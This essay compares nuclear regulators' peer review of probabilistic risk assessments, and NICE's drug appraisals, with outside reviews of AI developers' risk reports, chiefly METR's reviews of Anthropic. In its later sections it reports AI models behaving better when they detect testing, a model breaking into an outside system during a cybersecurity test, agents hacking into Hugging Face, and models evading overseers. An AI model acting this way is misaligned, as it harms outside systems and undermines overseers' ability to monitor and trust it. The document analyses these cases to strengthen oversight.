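In 1979 the NRC promised to make peer review a regular part of its work on risk. Ten years later, it set up a special committee to review its draft successor to the Reactor Safety Study. Plant owners now build their own probabilistic risk assessments, and the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.200, Revision 3, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), describes how to check them.

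An owner usually submits a PRA because it wants something. It might ask, for example, to keep a backup diesel generator out of service for longer while staff repair it. The owner then has to show that the extra risk is small, so it gains from a low estimate, as a bank or an AI developer does. The procedure has six steps:

1. Two engineering societies, ASME and the American Nuclear Society, publish a standard for what an acceptable PRA must contain. The NRC endorses it, with corrections where it disagrees.
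2. The owner builds a PRA of the plant as it actually stands and runs, and updates it when the plant changes.
3. An outside team compares the PRA with the standard, requirement by requirement. It checks whether the analysts applied their methods correctly and whether their assumptions are reasonable, and it may walk through the plant to confirm what the PRA assumes.
4. The team records deficiencies as "facts and observations".
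5. The owner corrects them, and independent assessors can check the corrections and close the findings.
6. The NRC's staff examine the key assumptions and whatever worried the reviewers, and normally leave the rest of the PRA alone.

The standard specifies what analysts must do but not how. For example, it might require an estimate of how often operators make a certain mistake but leave the choice of method to the owner. A PRA still meets a requirement if the analysts followed it in most places and made only a few slips, though the owner must fix those slips or show that they don't matter. If the analysts ignored the requirement throughout, the PRA does not meet it.

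Reviewers may not judge work that they or their direct supervisors did. They must have done the kind of analysis they are reviewing, not just reviewed it before. If the owner has used a newly developed method, a separate review must find the method acceptable. The owner can't rely on the method while serious findings on it remain open, unless the NRC examines the method directly.

#### A finding and its closure

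An invented case shows how a finding can change the result. Suppose a certain pump fails once every ten years. Operators can then prevent core damage by starting a backup pump or opening a valve. The owner's analysts estimate a 1% chance of missing each action and multiply the two, which gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing both. By this estimate, core damage from this cause would happen once in 100,000 years.

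The reviewers notice that the same crew, looking at the same alarms, has to take both actions. A crew that has misread the situation and missed the first is more likely to miss the second. The reviewers record a finding that the PRA treats dependent human errors as independent. The owner's analysts study the control room again and estimate that a crew that misses the first action has a 10% chance of missing the second. This raises the estimated frequency to once in 10,000 years, ten times the original figure.

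The assessors should not close the finding just because the number has changed. They need to see the evidence for the 10% and find out whether the analysts looked for the same mistake elsewhere in the PRA, since a team that overlooked one pair of linked actions has probably overlooked others.

Owners did not always go this far. In a working paper with industry, the NRC (2014) complained that some had only written that they disagreed with the reviewers, or had not dealt with the full extent of a problem. Some dismissed a finding as "documentation only". But if an owner could not produce a calculation the reviewers had asked for, that calculation remained unchecked even after the owner filed the missing document.

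At that time there was no formal process for closing findings, so owners had to report old ones again with every application. Industry representatives argued that a company's own employee could close a finding independently if that person had not worked on the PRA. The NRC's staff replied that some bias would remain. Companies tend to use the same methods at all their plants, so an employee who rejected a correction at one plant might be creating work at their own. The NRC accepted a formal process in 2017. An owner may still use a PRA with open findings but must explain how each one affects the application.

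### What the regulator saves and what it misses

Under this procedure, NRC staff do not have to examine every PRA in depth. They can still audit one, and the NRC has its own risk models of the plants. An AI regulator with a few specialists and a few dozen reports to review each year would also have reason to let others do most of the checking.

#### Reviewers from the same industry

Lewis and colleagues noted in 1978 that a very large share of the Americans able to review a reactor study worked in the reactor industry, where there were "surely some inhibitions". The present rules hardly change this, because most people who have built probabilistic risk assessments did so while working for plant owners or their contractors. Reactor owners' associations have run many of the reviews. By 2014 there were too few qualified reviewers for hazards such as fires and earthquakes, and experienced reviewers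 were retiring about as fast as new ones learned the work.

Even honest reviewers can have a conflict of interest, because someone who objects to a common shortcut at another company's plant may have to explain why their own plant uses it. But an outsider with no experience of reactors would probably have missed the air tank at Browns Ferry. The Lewis panel avoided part of this problem because the regulator chose its members and picked people who would disagree with one another. A regulator could choose reviewers of AI risk estimates in the same way and charge the developer for the review.

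#### Meeting the standard and being right

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) can meet every requirement of the standard and still give the wrong answer. Vesna Dimitrijevic, a member of the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety, raised this problem at a September 2021 meeting (*Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Future Plant Designs Subcommittee*, 2021). She said the standard doesn't tell analysts how to meet a requirement, so applicants can choose different methods, and nobody guarantees that those methods are technically correct. Hanh Phan, of the NRC's staff, called this a great point and said the staff would rely on the peer review and then evaluate the results for each application. He added that they might make the wording clearer.

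Reviewers look at methods as well as compliance, but they judge the methods by what other specialists do. Lewis and colleagues wrote that peer review does not assure that work is right, only that it "conforms to the normal quality standards current in the trade". The seven teams that assessed the ammonia store all followed accepted practice, so a reviewer might have passed every one of their widely different estimates.

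#### Hazards outside the scope

Reviewers can only check a PRA against the hazards that the standard and the owner have included. Many PRAs leave some out. The NRC allows this if the owner compensates, for example by limiting the change it wants to make or by showing with a rough upper estimate that the missing risk is small. The owner is supposed to quantify any hazard that it can't show is insignificant to the decision.

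The Fukushima disaster shows how much an omission from a risk study can matter. In March 2011 an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, a tsunami flooded most of its backup generators, and three reactor cores melted. In 1978 Lewis and colleagues had listed tsunamis among the events that could disable several safety systems at once. In 2008 the plant's owner, TEPCO, had calculated that a wave of more than 15 meters could hit the site, far higher than the plant could withstand. But TEPCO's probabilistic studies had dealt mainly with failures inside the plant. The plant never went through the American review procedure, but a review that compared those studies with a standard for internal failures could have approved them. The NRC's current guide lists tsunamis among the floods that analysts should consider.

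A whole industry can also omit the same risk by convention. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, criticized US plant risk studies for assuming that aging causes no damage, although aging materials had killed four workers. It also criticized them for assuming that the vessel holding the reactor core could not fail, although a brittle vessel had forced the Yankee Rowe plant to close, and that workers make far fewer mistakes than have been recorded.

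The NRC's guide partly addresses this by requiring owners to update their PRAs with the plant's own operating history, so if aging makes pumps fail more often, the estimate should rise. This doesn't help with a part that has never failed, such as the reactor vessel. According to the guide, PRAs do not normally include pipe failures, and owners must include them only where they bear directly on the decision, as when an owner wants to change how it inspects pipes. On human error, Lewis and colleagues thought that the Reactor Safety Study had probably given operators too little credit for stopping accidents, which would make its risk estimate too high. Still, a reviewer who shares the industry's conventions is unlikely to record those conventions as findings.

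### Reactors with little history

Commercial power reactors in the United States use ordinary water for cooling, and the procedure was developed for them. Companies now want to build reactors that use gas, liquid metal or molten salt instead. These designs resemble AI more closely because they have little operating history and the regulator has to judge many of them before anyone has built one.

In March 2022, the NRC issued a guide to judging probabilistic risk assessments for non-light-water reactors, for a two-year trial. On August 20, 2026, it issued a revision with minimal changes, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026). A second trial, lasting three years, follows a public comment period that ended in October. The guide contains no final positions because the staff think the best way to solve the remaining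 technical problems is to try it on real applications. An AI regulator could likewise publish provisional rules for risk models and revise them as developers submit estimates.

The standard behind the new guide has 1,233 detailed requirements, about 80% of them taken from the standard for water-cooled reactors. It is broader than that standard, and requires analysts to consider every source of radioactive material at the plant and every state the plant can be in, including shutdown, and to follow each accident through to its effects on people. If the plant hasn't been built yet, reviewers may inspect a computer model instead of walking through the plant, and they must identify the assumptions that someone will need to confirm later.

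Dennis Bley, who chaired the 2021 meeting, wanted analysts to look for a new design's possible accidents by starting with a blank sheet of paper and a structured search, and to compare the result with existing lists only afterward. He said research has shown that starting with the list for existing reactors and crossing out whatever doesn't apply causes significant anchoring, meaning that people stay too close to their starting point. Crossing out items also won't reveal accidents that only the new design can have, because they were never on the old list. Bley thought the standard handled this well, and was disappointed that the NRC's staff had not stressed it in their guide.

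Reviewers of an AI developer's risk model can make the same mistake. The European code lists four risks for developers to consider, and Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe. Reviewers who read Anthropic's list first will tend to check whether the company has handled those eight well. They could instead write their own list before opening the report, which would take a few days and show what the company's list lacks.

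### What AI reviewers do not have

Nuclear reviewers compare a PRA with a standard that specialists have argued over for years. AI has no equivalent, so two reviewers of the same risk model may apply different tests without realizing it. Writing and endorsing a standard is also slow. The NRC's 2020 guide relies on the standard's 2009 edition. The engineering societies published a new edition in 2022, but as of March 2025 NRC staff were still planning to revise the guide to endorse it, according to the NRC's *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program*. An AI standard that took as long would describe models no longer in use. It would therefore have to cover things that change slowly, such as how to treat dependent steps or record where a parameter came from, and leave particular tests and scenarios to documents that are quicker to revise.

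Reactor analysts have also agreed on where a calculation should stop. For water-cooled reactors, the usual end point is core damage, which roughly means that the core has overheated and enough fuel is badly damaged that a release could harm people outside the plant. Analysts can estimate how often this happens without predicting the wind or the speed of an evacuation, and the NRC can use the estimates to compare plants and set numerical limits. This end point is harder to apply to new designs. In some molten-salt reactors the fuel is liquid from the start, so melting can't mark an accident, and the standard for new designs therefore covers accidents through to their effects on people.

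Reviewers can't easily compare AI risk models because the models have different end points. SaferAI's models estimate yearly economic damage, California's law concerns the harm from a single incident, and Anthropic's formula gives expected catastrophic harm. Developers could agree on some intermediate end points, such as an AI model running on computers outside its developer's control, or a criminal group obtaining a working attack on a certain kind of target. Each would need a definition precise enough for two teams to agree on whether it had happened.

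Nuclear and AI risk models differ most in the data available on components. Suppose a reactor accident needs three independent failures, each with a 1% chance. In 10,000 trials, each failure would happen about 100 times, while the chance of even one accident would be only about 1%. Engineers can therefore learn how the parts fail long before an accident happens, and a reviewer can compare a plant owner's figure for a pump with the records of many similar pumps. No such shared records exist for AI safeguards. Developers replace safeguards often, and attackers who study them can make them more likely to fail, which isn't true of someone studying a pump. AI companies do have some of the data, such as how often a filter blocks requests of a given kind and how often testers get past it. A first standard could require developers to report these rates in a common form, along with the share of traffic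 that each filter covers.

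## Outside reviews of AI developers' risk reports

Nobody has written such a standard for AI yet, but outsiders have begun to review developers' risk reports. The fullest public record comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models and has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. Anthropic's reports consist mostly of qualitative arguments, so METR's reviewers can seldom redo a calculation the way the Lewis panel did with the leaking strontium. They have to judge whether the evidence supports each claim and ask the company for more if it doesn't.

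### The first two reviews

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with a review by two of its own researchers and with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR had read drafts with and without the redactions, but it had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust. It warned that its process would not be reliable if a developer tried to game it.

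In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. This time METR received a version that included five passages missing from the public one, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but found several of the supporting claims weak. It worried most that the model might recognize when it was being tested and behave better as a result, a problem known as evaluation awareness. METR also knew of some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed, and suspected they had missed more.

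METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Neither METR nor Anthropic knew at the time that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a real outside system during a cybersecurity test in January. Anthropic didn't discover the break-in until August, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). METR's statement was accurate because the incident happened in a test and not in public use, but the absence of known incidents is weaker evidence when the company can overlook a break-in for seven months.

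Anthropic found the break-in while putting together transcripts to share with METR. It had already searched about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents and reported three, but that search had missed the set of transcripts containing this fourth one. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. An outside review can therefore help before the reviewer has read anything, because the company has to collect its records for someone else.

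### A survey of 16 employees

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, is the best example of what a reviewer can find in an argument without numbers. Anthropic had argued in February that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field was very low. It used AI research as an early indicator for other fields because it understands AI research best. Anthropic reasoned that if the model couldn't replace an entry-level AI researcher, it was not close to automating research that could do great harm.

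Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own employees. The most important question was whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at one in a million would have had to choose the same answer. METR points out that, going by this question alone, the probability could be anywhere from 0% to 50%, which is far too wide a range to support calling it "very low".

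Five of the 16 did not choose that answer at first. Anthropic sent direct messages only to those five. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It explained that the five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. METR thought an accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them after a follow-up, and one did not directly answer.

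METR saw only summaries of the follow-up messages and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. It still thought that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. Even without pressure, rechecking only the high answers biases the results. If 6 of 16 employees misread a question, and 3 answer too high and 3 too low, the company corrects the 3 high answers but keeps the 3 low ones, which make the AI model look less capable.

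The survey's wording may also have lowered employees' answers. Its title mentioned ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy, and its first line described their answers as a main input in deciding whether to rule that level out or in. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also doubted that employees could judge such things well, because its own experiments on programmers' productivity had made it skeptical of what people say about AI's effect on their work.

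The survey asked about full automation, so even a flawless version would not have made Anthropic's argument sound. METR objected that AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it. If AI models wrote the code, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while humans only chose the direction, progress could still become fast enough to be dangerous. METR also thought Anthropic should have justified, not just stated, its assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields.

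Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. Two things persuaded it: its own tests of Opus 4.6, and the lack of credible reports that anyone had used the model to automate a key field, even after months on public sale. The lack of reports is better evidence about capability than about rare disasters, because if Opus 4.6 could have done a researcher's whole job, some of its many users would probably have noticed. But this evidence isn't available on the day of a release, or ever for a model that stays inside the company. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has such a model, called Model 2, which it doesn't plan to release.

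### How METR grades a claim

METR picks out a report's main claims and assesses each in three ways. Analytical rigor covers whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether the company is suitably confident in it. Adequacy of information covers whether the company has explained its evidence clearly or left gaps it could easily fill. METR grades each of these as "sufficient", "significant issue(s)" or "critical issue(s)". Agreement is METR's own view of whether the claim is true, given all the evidence it knows of. Here are its grades for the automated-research argument, after some expected corrections by Anthropic.

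| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigor | Adequacy of information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 can't fully automate research in key fields, and isn't very close | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| That is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
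| It would still be very low if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Yes |
| If Anthropic becomes less sure of the first claim, its reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Not applicable | Yes |

With separate grades, METR could accept the premise and the conclusion while doubting that the premise supports the conclusion. A single overall verdict would have hidden that doubt, and most readers would have remembered only that METR agreed.

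However, a regulator should not copy the scale's definition of a critical issue, which is one serious enough to make METR significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion. METR had already accepted that conclusion based on outside evidence, so no flaw in Anthropic's argument could count as critical. METR acknowledges that without that evidence it would have requested much more information, and would have called some issues critical if Anthropic had not provided enough. A regulator could ask reviewers to grade the argument as if they knew nothing else, and to say separately whether they think the conclusion is right.

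METR published two versions of the review. The original covers the April 27 version of Anthropic's report. The updated version accounts for two corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make: disclosing the missing answer and stating that the survey assumed only "modest" improvements to the tools. Because of these corrections, METR dropped two of its objections and raised its rating of Anthropic's presentation of the evidence from "significant issue" to "sufficient". The corrections did not make the survey itself any stronger. US nuclear regulators complained about the same thing when plant owners treated a finding as a paperwork problem. METR did leave both versions online and told readers to use the original.

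METR suggested offering employees an answer such as "<1% chance", or letting them enter any percentage. It also asked for more participants, neutral wording and a description of how long each person had used the model. These changes could not help with Anthropic's next concern, Claude Mythos Preview, a model more capable than Opus 4.6. Anthropic had it by the time METR finished the review, which had started on March 6, but neither the report nor the review covered it.

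### Two reviews of the August 2026 report

Jurkovic and colleagues published METR's review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report in October 2026. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

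They had good reason to rely on limited capabilities. An AI model that can't evade its overseers won't do so, whatever its goals. Evidence that training has given it good goals comes largely from its behavior in tests, which may be misleading if the model recognizes that it is being tested. Evidence that safeguards work depends on the monitoring that METR had come to doubt.

A risk estimate that is low because a model's capabilities are limited may not hold for later, more capable models. Suppose a misaligned model could do $2 million of harm and the safeguards stop half of it, so $1 million gets through. If the next model could do $100 million of harm and the safeguards are no better, $50 million gets through. Anthropic lists, among the limitations of its argument, that the relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. A regulator who reads that the risk is "low" therefore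 needs to know which part of the argument supports that estimate.

METR had seen far more of the company's data by the time it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early-warning threshold by then. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets the threshold in its July policy if its AI capabilities are improving, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause, rather than extra computing power or some other input.

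Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

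The public statement may well have been true, but a reader would have taken it to mean that the threshold was not close. Only someone with both versions could see how much doubt the public one left out. A regulator could prevent this without special access by requiring the developer to publish its estimate and the range around it whenever it claims to be below a threshold. Anthropic later wrote, in the filing for its stock-market listing, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee who did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

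### Who controls what the reviewer sees and publishes

Anthropic could have blocked the May and October reviews entirely, but it allowed both without redactions. An unused veto can still matter, because a reviewer who wants to publish may soften criticism in advance, and the public can't know how many reviews were never published. Anthropic reduced the second problem by letting METR disclose the May review while it was under way. In that review, METR wrote that it wanted to move to terms that would let a company redact a review but not block it.

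In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff now have "employee-like access" and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. Akinai (2026), reporting for a Japanese news site, writes that they can use the company's tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team does, and that Anthropic has given them hardware and a place to work. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

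OpenAI has also moved toward outside review. In August METR investigated how OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks by themselves, had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) sets out the terms. In November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

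| Arrangement | Access | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, May 2026 review | Private supplement, survey questions, written answers | Could veto or redact, did neither |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 review | The internal version of the report and nothing else | Could veto or redact, did neither |
| METR at Anthropic, November 2026 review | Private report and extensive internal data | Could redact private information |
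| METR at Anthropic, terms announced in October 2026 | Similar to an employee's | No veto, narrow redactions |
| METR at OpenAI, August 2026 investigation | Six days on site over three visits, to answer seven agreed questions | Could redact, but cut nothing important to the conclusions, according to METR |
| Four assessors at OpenAI, announced in November 2026 | Within a scope agreed with each | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

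Giving reviewers more access has not always let the public read more. Alongside its November review, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its own estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Between August 12 and October 29, Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers, though it could refuse any request. METR discloses in the report that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The lightly resourced reviews had no redactions, perhaps because they contained less sensitive information.

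METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. These disclosures stop a company from quietly removing an awkward result, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. Brinsa quotes METR's view that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

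### Is METR independent?

Relying on METR's judgment is reasonable only if METR has no reason to go easy on Anthropic. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that METR has several such reasons. Gyges first cites METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared center where some of those employees also work. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would have to refuse the job.

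METR's financial ties to AI companies are less direct. METR takes no cash from them for its reviews but accepts free tokens, the units in which companies sell use of their AI models. Gyges thinks these are worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving supported the organization from which METR split off, and later funded a RAND Corporation program that gave METR 10 million dollars. Gyges suspects that everyone knew the RAND money would go to METR, but admits to having no proof. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic, where he co-wrote the pilot report that METR reviewed in 2025.

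Gyges's remaining objections are about the difference in size and power between METR and Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors work for a government and the bank can't remove them. METR's staff know that Anthropic can end their access at any time.

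METR's published work answers part of this. METR caught the miscounted survey answer, called two reports inadequate and, just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, told the public that the company might have crossed a threshold. Gyges wrote in September, before that last statement. But METR also accepted Anthropic's main conclusion in March, May, October and November. An honest reviewer would do that if Anthropic were right, and so would a biased reviewer who criticized the details but accepted the main conclusion regardless. A regulator could tell them apart by giving some of the same reports to a second team with no such ties and comparing the grades.

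The objection about size is weaker for reviews than for supervision. A handful of people found the main flaws in the February report, but they could not have watched thousands of employees for broken safety commitments, which is closer to what Amodei proposed. Gyges treats the objection about power as the least important, but it may be the hardest to answer, because METR's integrity does not give it the right to stay.

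Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, which could make Accenture less independent. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least a billion dollars in this work over five years. Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators who own shares in the company or depend on it. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Anthropic concedes that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). A regulator could pool funding by collecting a levy from all the large developers and using it to pay reviewers.

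### Public evidence and company secrets

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra raises a different worry, that auditors have little to audit. Accountants can check a company's books against settled rules, but she argues that AI companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether an AI model would try to escape human control. She thinks outside investigators should first produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can.

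Cotra expects three benefits. Companies would learn about one another's safety practices, which they rarely share in private for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from speed, could join the debate over standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and she says a careful reader can interpret the report on it about as well as she can. The November assessment of Anthropic falls well short of that standard.

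Reviewers can still audit some claims now, without a science of misalignment, such as whether 15 or 16 people answered a question or what share of traffic a weapons filter covers. Cotra's argument applies more strongly to overall verdicts such as "low", because two competent reviewers could read the same evidence and disagree. A reviewer's endorsement of such a verdict means little unless others can see the reasons for it.

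Developers reply that they can't publish everything. Anthropic says some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the information to evaluators, who report their evidence and conclusions to the public. It said the November redactions were also meant to avoid helping other developers go faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

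These reasons are reasonable, since publishing methods for speeding up AI research could make the race between companies more dangerous, and describing gaps in monitoring could help someone exploit them. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider can't tell which purpose a given redaction serves. It would help if someone other than the developer decided what to redact. A regulator could read the full text, allow redactions that prevent a specific harm, and require a summary or a rough range in place of whatever the company removes.

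### What a regulator could do that an invited reviewer can't

A regulator with legal powers could demand documents that the company would prefer not to hand over. In the survey case, it could have demanded the original answers and follow-up messages instead of the summaries METR received. It could also ask every developer the same questions and penalize false answers. The EU's AI Act already lets the Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models and appoint independent experts to evaluate a model.

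The regulator could also choose the reviewer, as the NRC did when it picked the Lewis panel for its range of views. A reviewer appointed by the regulator has less to fear from annoying the developer, and the developer can't end a review that is going badly for it. The regulator could set the timetable too, so that the review of an AI model is finished before the developer has built a better one.

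A reviewer's legal powers can make a developer less candid. Employees may speak less freely to someone who can fine their employer, and the company's lawyers may want to attend every interview. A developer may also write down fewer of its doubts if it knows that a regulator will read them, and the doubt in Anthropic's private report was the most useful thing METR found there. Legal powers also don't guarantee good results. Bank supervisors had extensive powers and still approved risk models whose estimates were well below actual defaults. There is a case for keeping invited reviewers such as METR alongside the official ones, and for letting them tell the regulator what they can't tell the public.

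The largest difference between METR and a regulator is what each can do after a review. METR judged that the survey could not support Anthropic's conclusion, but it could only recommend a better survey next time. A regulator could have refused to accept the argument until Anthropic surveyed its employees again, with answer options that went lower than "under 50%". With 16 participants, this could have taken a few days or less.

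## Independent re-estimation by a second team

In a better survey, Anthropic would still have chosen the participants and counted the answers. A regulator can instead have its own staff, or an outside group it pays, estimate the same risk. This second team can rerun the developer's risk model, change its assumptions, or build a separate model.

Rerunning the developer's calculation with the same inputs catches slips, such as a spreadsheet that uses 20 attempts a year where the text gives 200. The Lewis panel found a strontium error in the Reactor Safety Study this way. But a rerun keeps any bad assumptions, so a matching result shows only that the developer did the calculation it described.

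A second team can change the developer's assumptions to see how much each one affects the risk estimate. For example, if the team doubts that safeguards block 90% of harm, it can assume 50% instead, and the estimated harm that gets through rises fivefold. But changing values can't add a scenario that the developer's risk model lacks, so if the model omits theft of the AI system, the new estimate will omit it too.

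A team that builds a separate risk model can find missing scenarios and dependences that the developer ignored, but its result is harder to interpret than a rerun. A different answer may mean only that the two teams made different reasonable choices, as the seven teams at the ammonia store did, whereas a different answer from a rerun means that somebody has made a mistake.

### The nuclear regulator's own risk models

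The NRC keeps its own risk model of each operating reactor in the United States, much as some central banks run their own models of banks' losses. It developed these Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models from simplified event trees that its analysts had used in the early 1980s. Each reactor's owner also has a PRA, which is usually more detailed.

The NRC uses SPAR models to help judge how serious a safety violation is. It grades violations green, white, yellow or red by how much they added to the chance of core damage, and each step up in color means roughly ten times the added risk. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of core damage when a certain pump works and 1 in 10,000 when it doesn't, and inspectors find that the pump was broken for three months. The violation added about a 1 in 44,000 chance of core damage, which makes it yellow. The owner might reply that operators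 had a 90% chance of restarting the pump in time. That assumption would cut the added risk tenfold and change the grade to white.

Nuclear plant owners care what color the NRC assigns to a finding. When the NRC issued yellow findings for both units at Arkansas Nuclear One, the plant left the category in which owners handle problems largely on their own.

In *Atomic Speedometers*, Lochbaum (2015), who worked for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, compared the NRC's risk estimates with plant owners' for yellow and red findings since 2000. The NRC's figure was higher in all 12 comparisons. The smallest gap was a factor of 2, at the Oconee plant, and six gaps were larger than a factor of 12. For a flood-protection violation at Watts Bar, the NRC's figure was nearly 800 times the owner's. Three of the four largest gaps involved flooding, perhaps because severe floods are rare and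 analysts have little data on them.

These cases exaggerate how much the NRC and the owners usually disagree. A finding becomes yellow or red because the NRC's estimate is high, so the list will contain many cases in which that estimate happened to be too high. A fair comparison would also include the findings that ended up green. Still, selection alone seems unlikely to produce a factor of 800.

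Lochbaum concludes that nobody should base decisions on either set of numbers until the two agree more closely. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of Proposed NRC Modifications to the Probabilistic Risk Assessment Process* (2017) reports a more hopeful explanation from NRC staff, who attributed the gaps largely to different input assumptions, such as the one about restarting the pump, and less to the risk models themselves. If the staff are right, the two sides can find the assumption behind a gap and argue about that.

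In 2016, the NRC considered giving up SPAR because of its cost. It stopped evaluating the option of relying on the owners' results because of concerns that this would compromise its independence. It also looked at running the owners' risk models itself, but these used at least four software packages, and owners showed little interest. Staff estimated that running the owners' models would cost $6.5 million to $16.9 million in the first year, compared with $5.4 million for keeping SPAR.

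### Drug companies' models in England

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises on which new drugs England's health service should pay for. The drug's maker submits a model of costs and benefits that estimates the drug's cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), roughly one extra year in full health. An academic group with no stake in the drug criticizes the model and reruns it with different assumptions, and a committee considers both versions. NICE generally accepts drugs that cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY.

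The academic groups ran their own analyses in 93 of 100 appraisals, most often over matters of judgment. Those analyses clearly influenced 47% of the final decisions.

Carroll, Houten and colleagues (2017), in *What Is the evidence from past National Institute of Health and Care*, examined what happened to companies' most favorable estimates. In 26 of 171 appraisals between 2009 and 2016, every figure from the company was below £10,000 per QALY or showed the drug to be both cheaper and better than its rivals. The committee approved the drug in 19 of these after its first meeting. It kept the company's figure in nine, and in the others, where it gave a clear figure of its own, that figure was higher.

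In the remaining seven, the committee decided that neither the company's analysis nor the academic group's was good enough, and asked for more. It eventually approved all seven, but limited three to some of the patients the company had wanted. One of the three was aripiprazole, for schizophrenia in teenagers.

| | Company's submission | After outside review |
|---|---|---|
| Drug used for comparison | Olanzapine | Risperidone |
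| Cost per QALY | £6,200 | Over £30,000 |
| Who should get aripiprazole first | Patients aged 15 to 17 | Only those who can't take risperidone |

The estimate rose almost fivefold or more, mainly because the committee considered risperidone the right comparison. The company's arithmetic may have been correct, so simply rerunning its calculation might have confirmed the £6,200 figure. The comparison drug is a baseline, and choosing it is like an AI developer choosing whether to compare against a world without AI or one with existing AI models.

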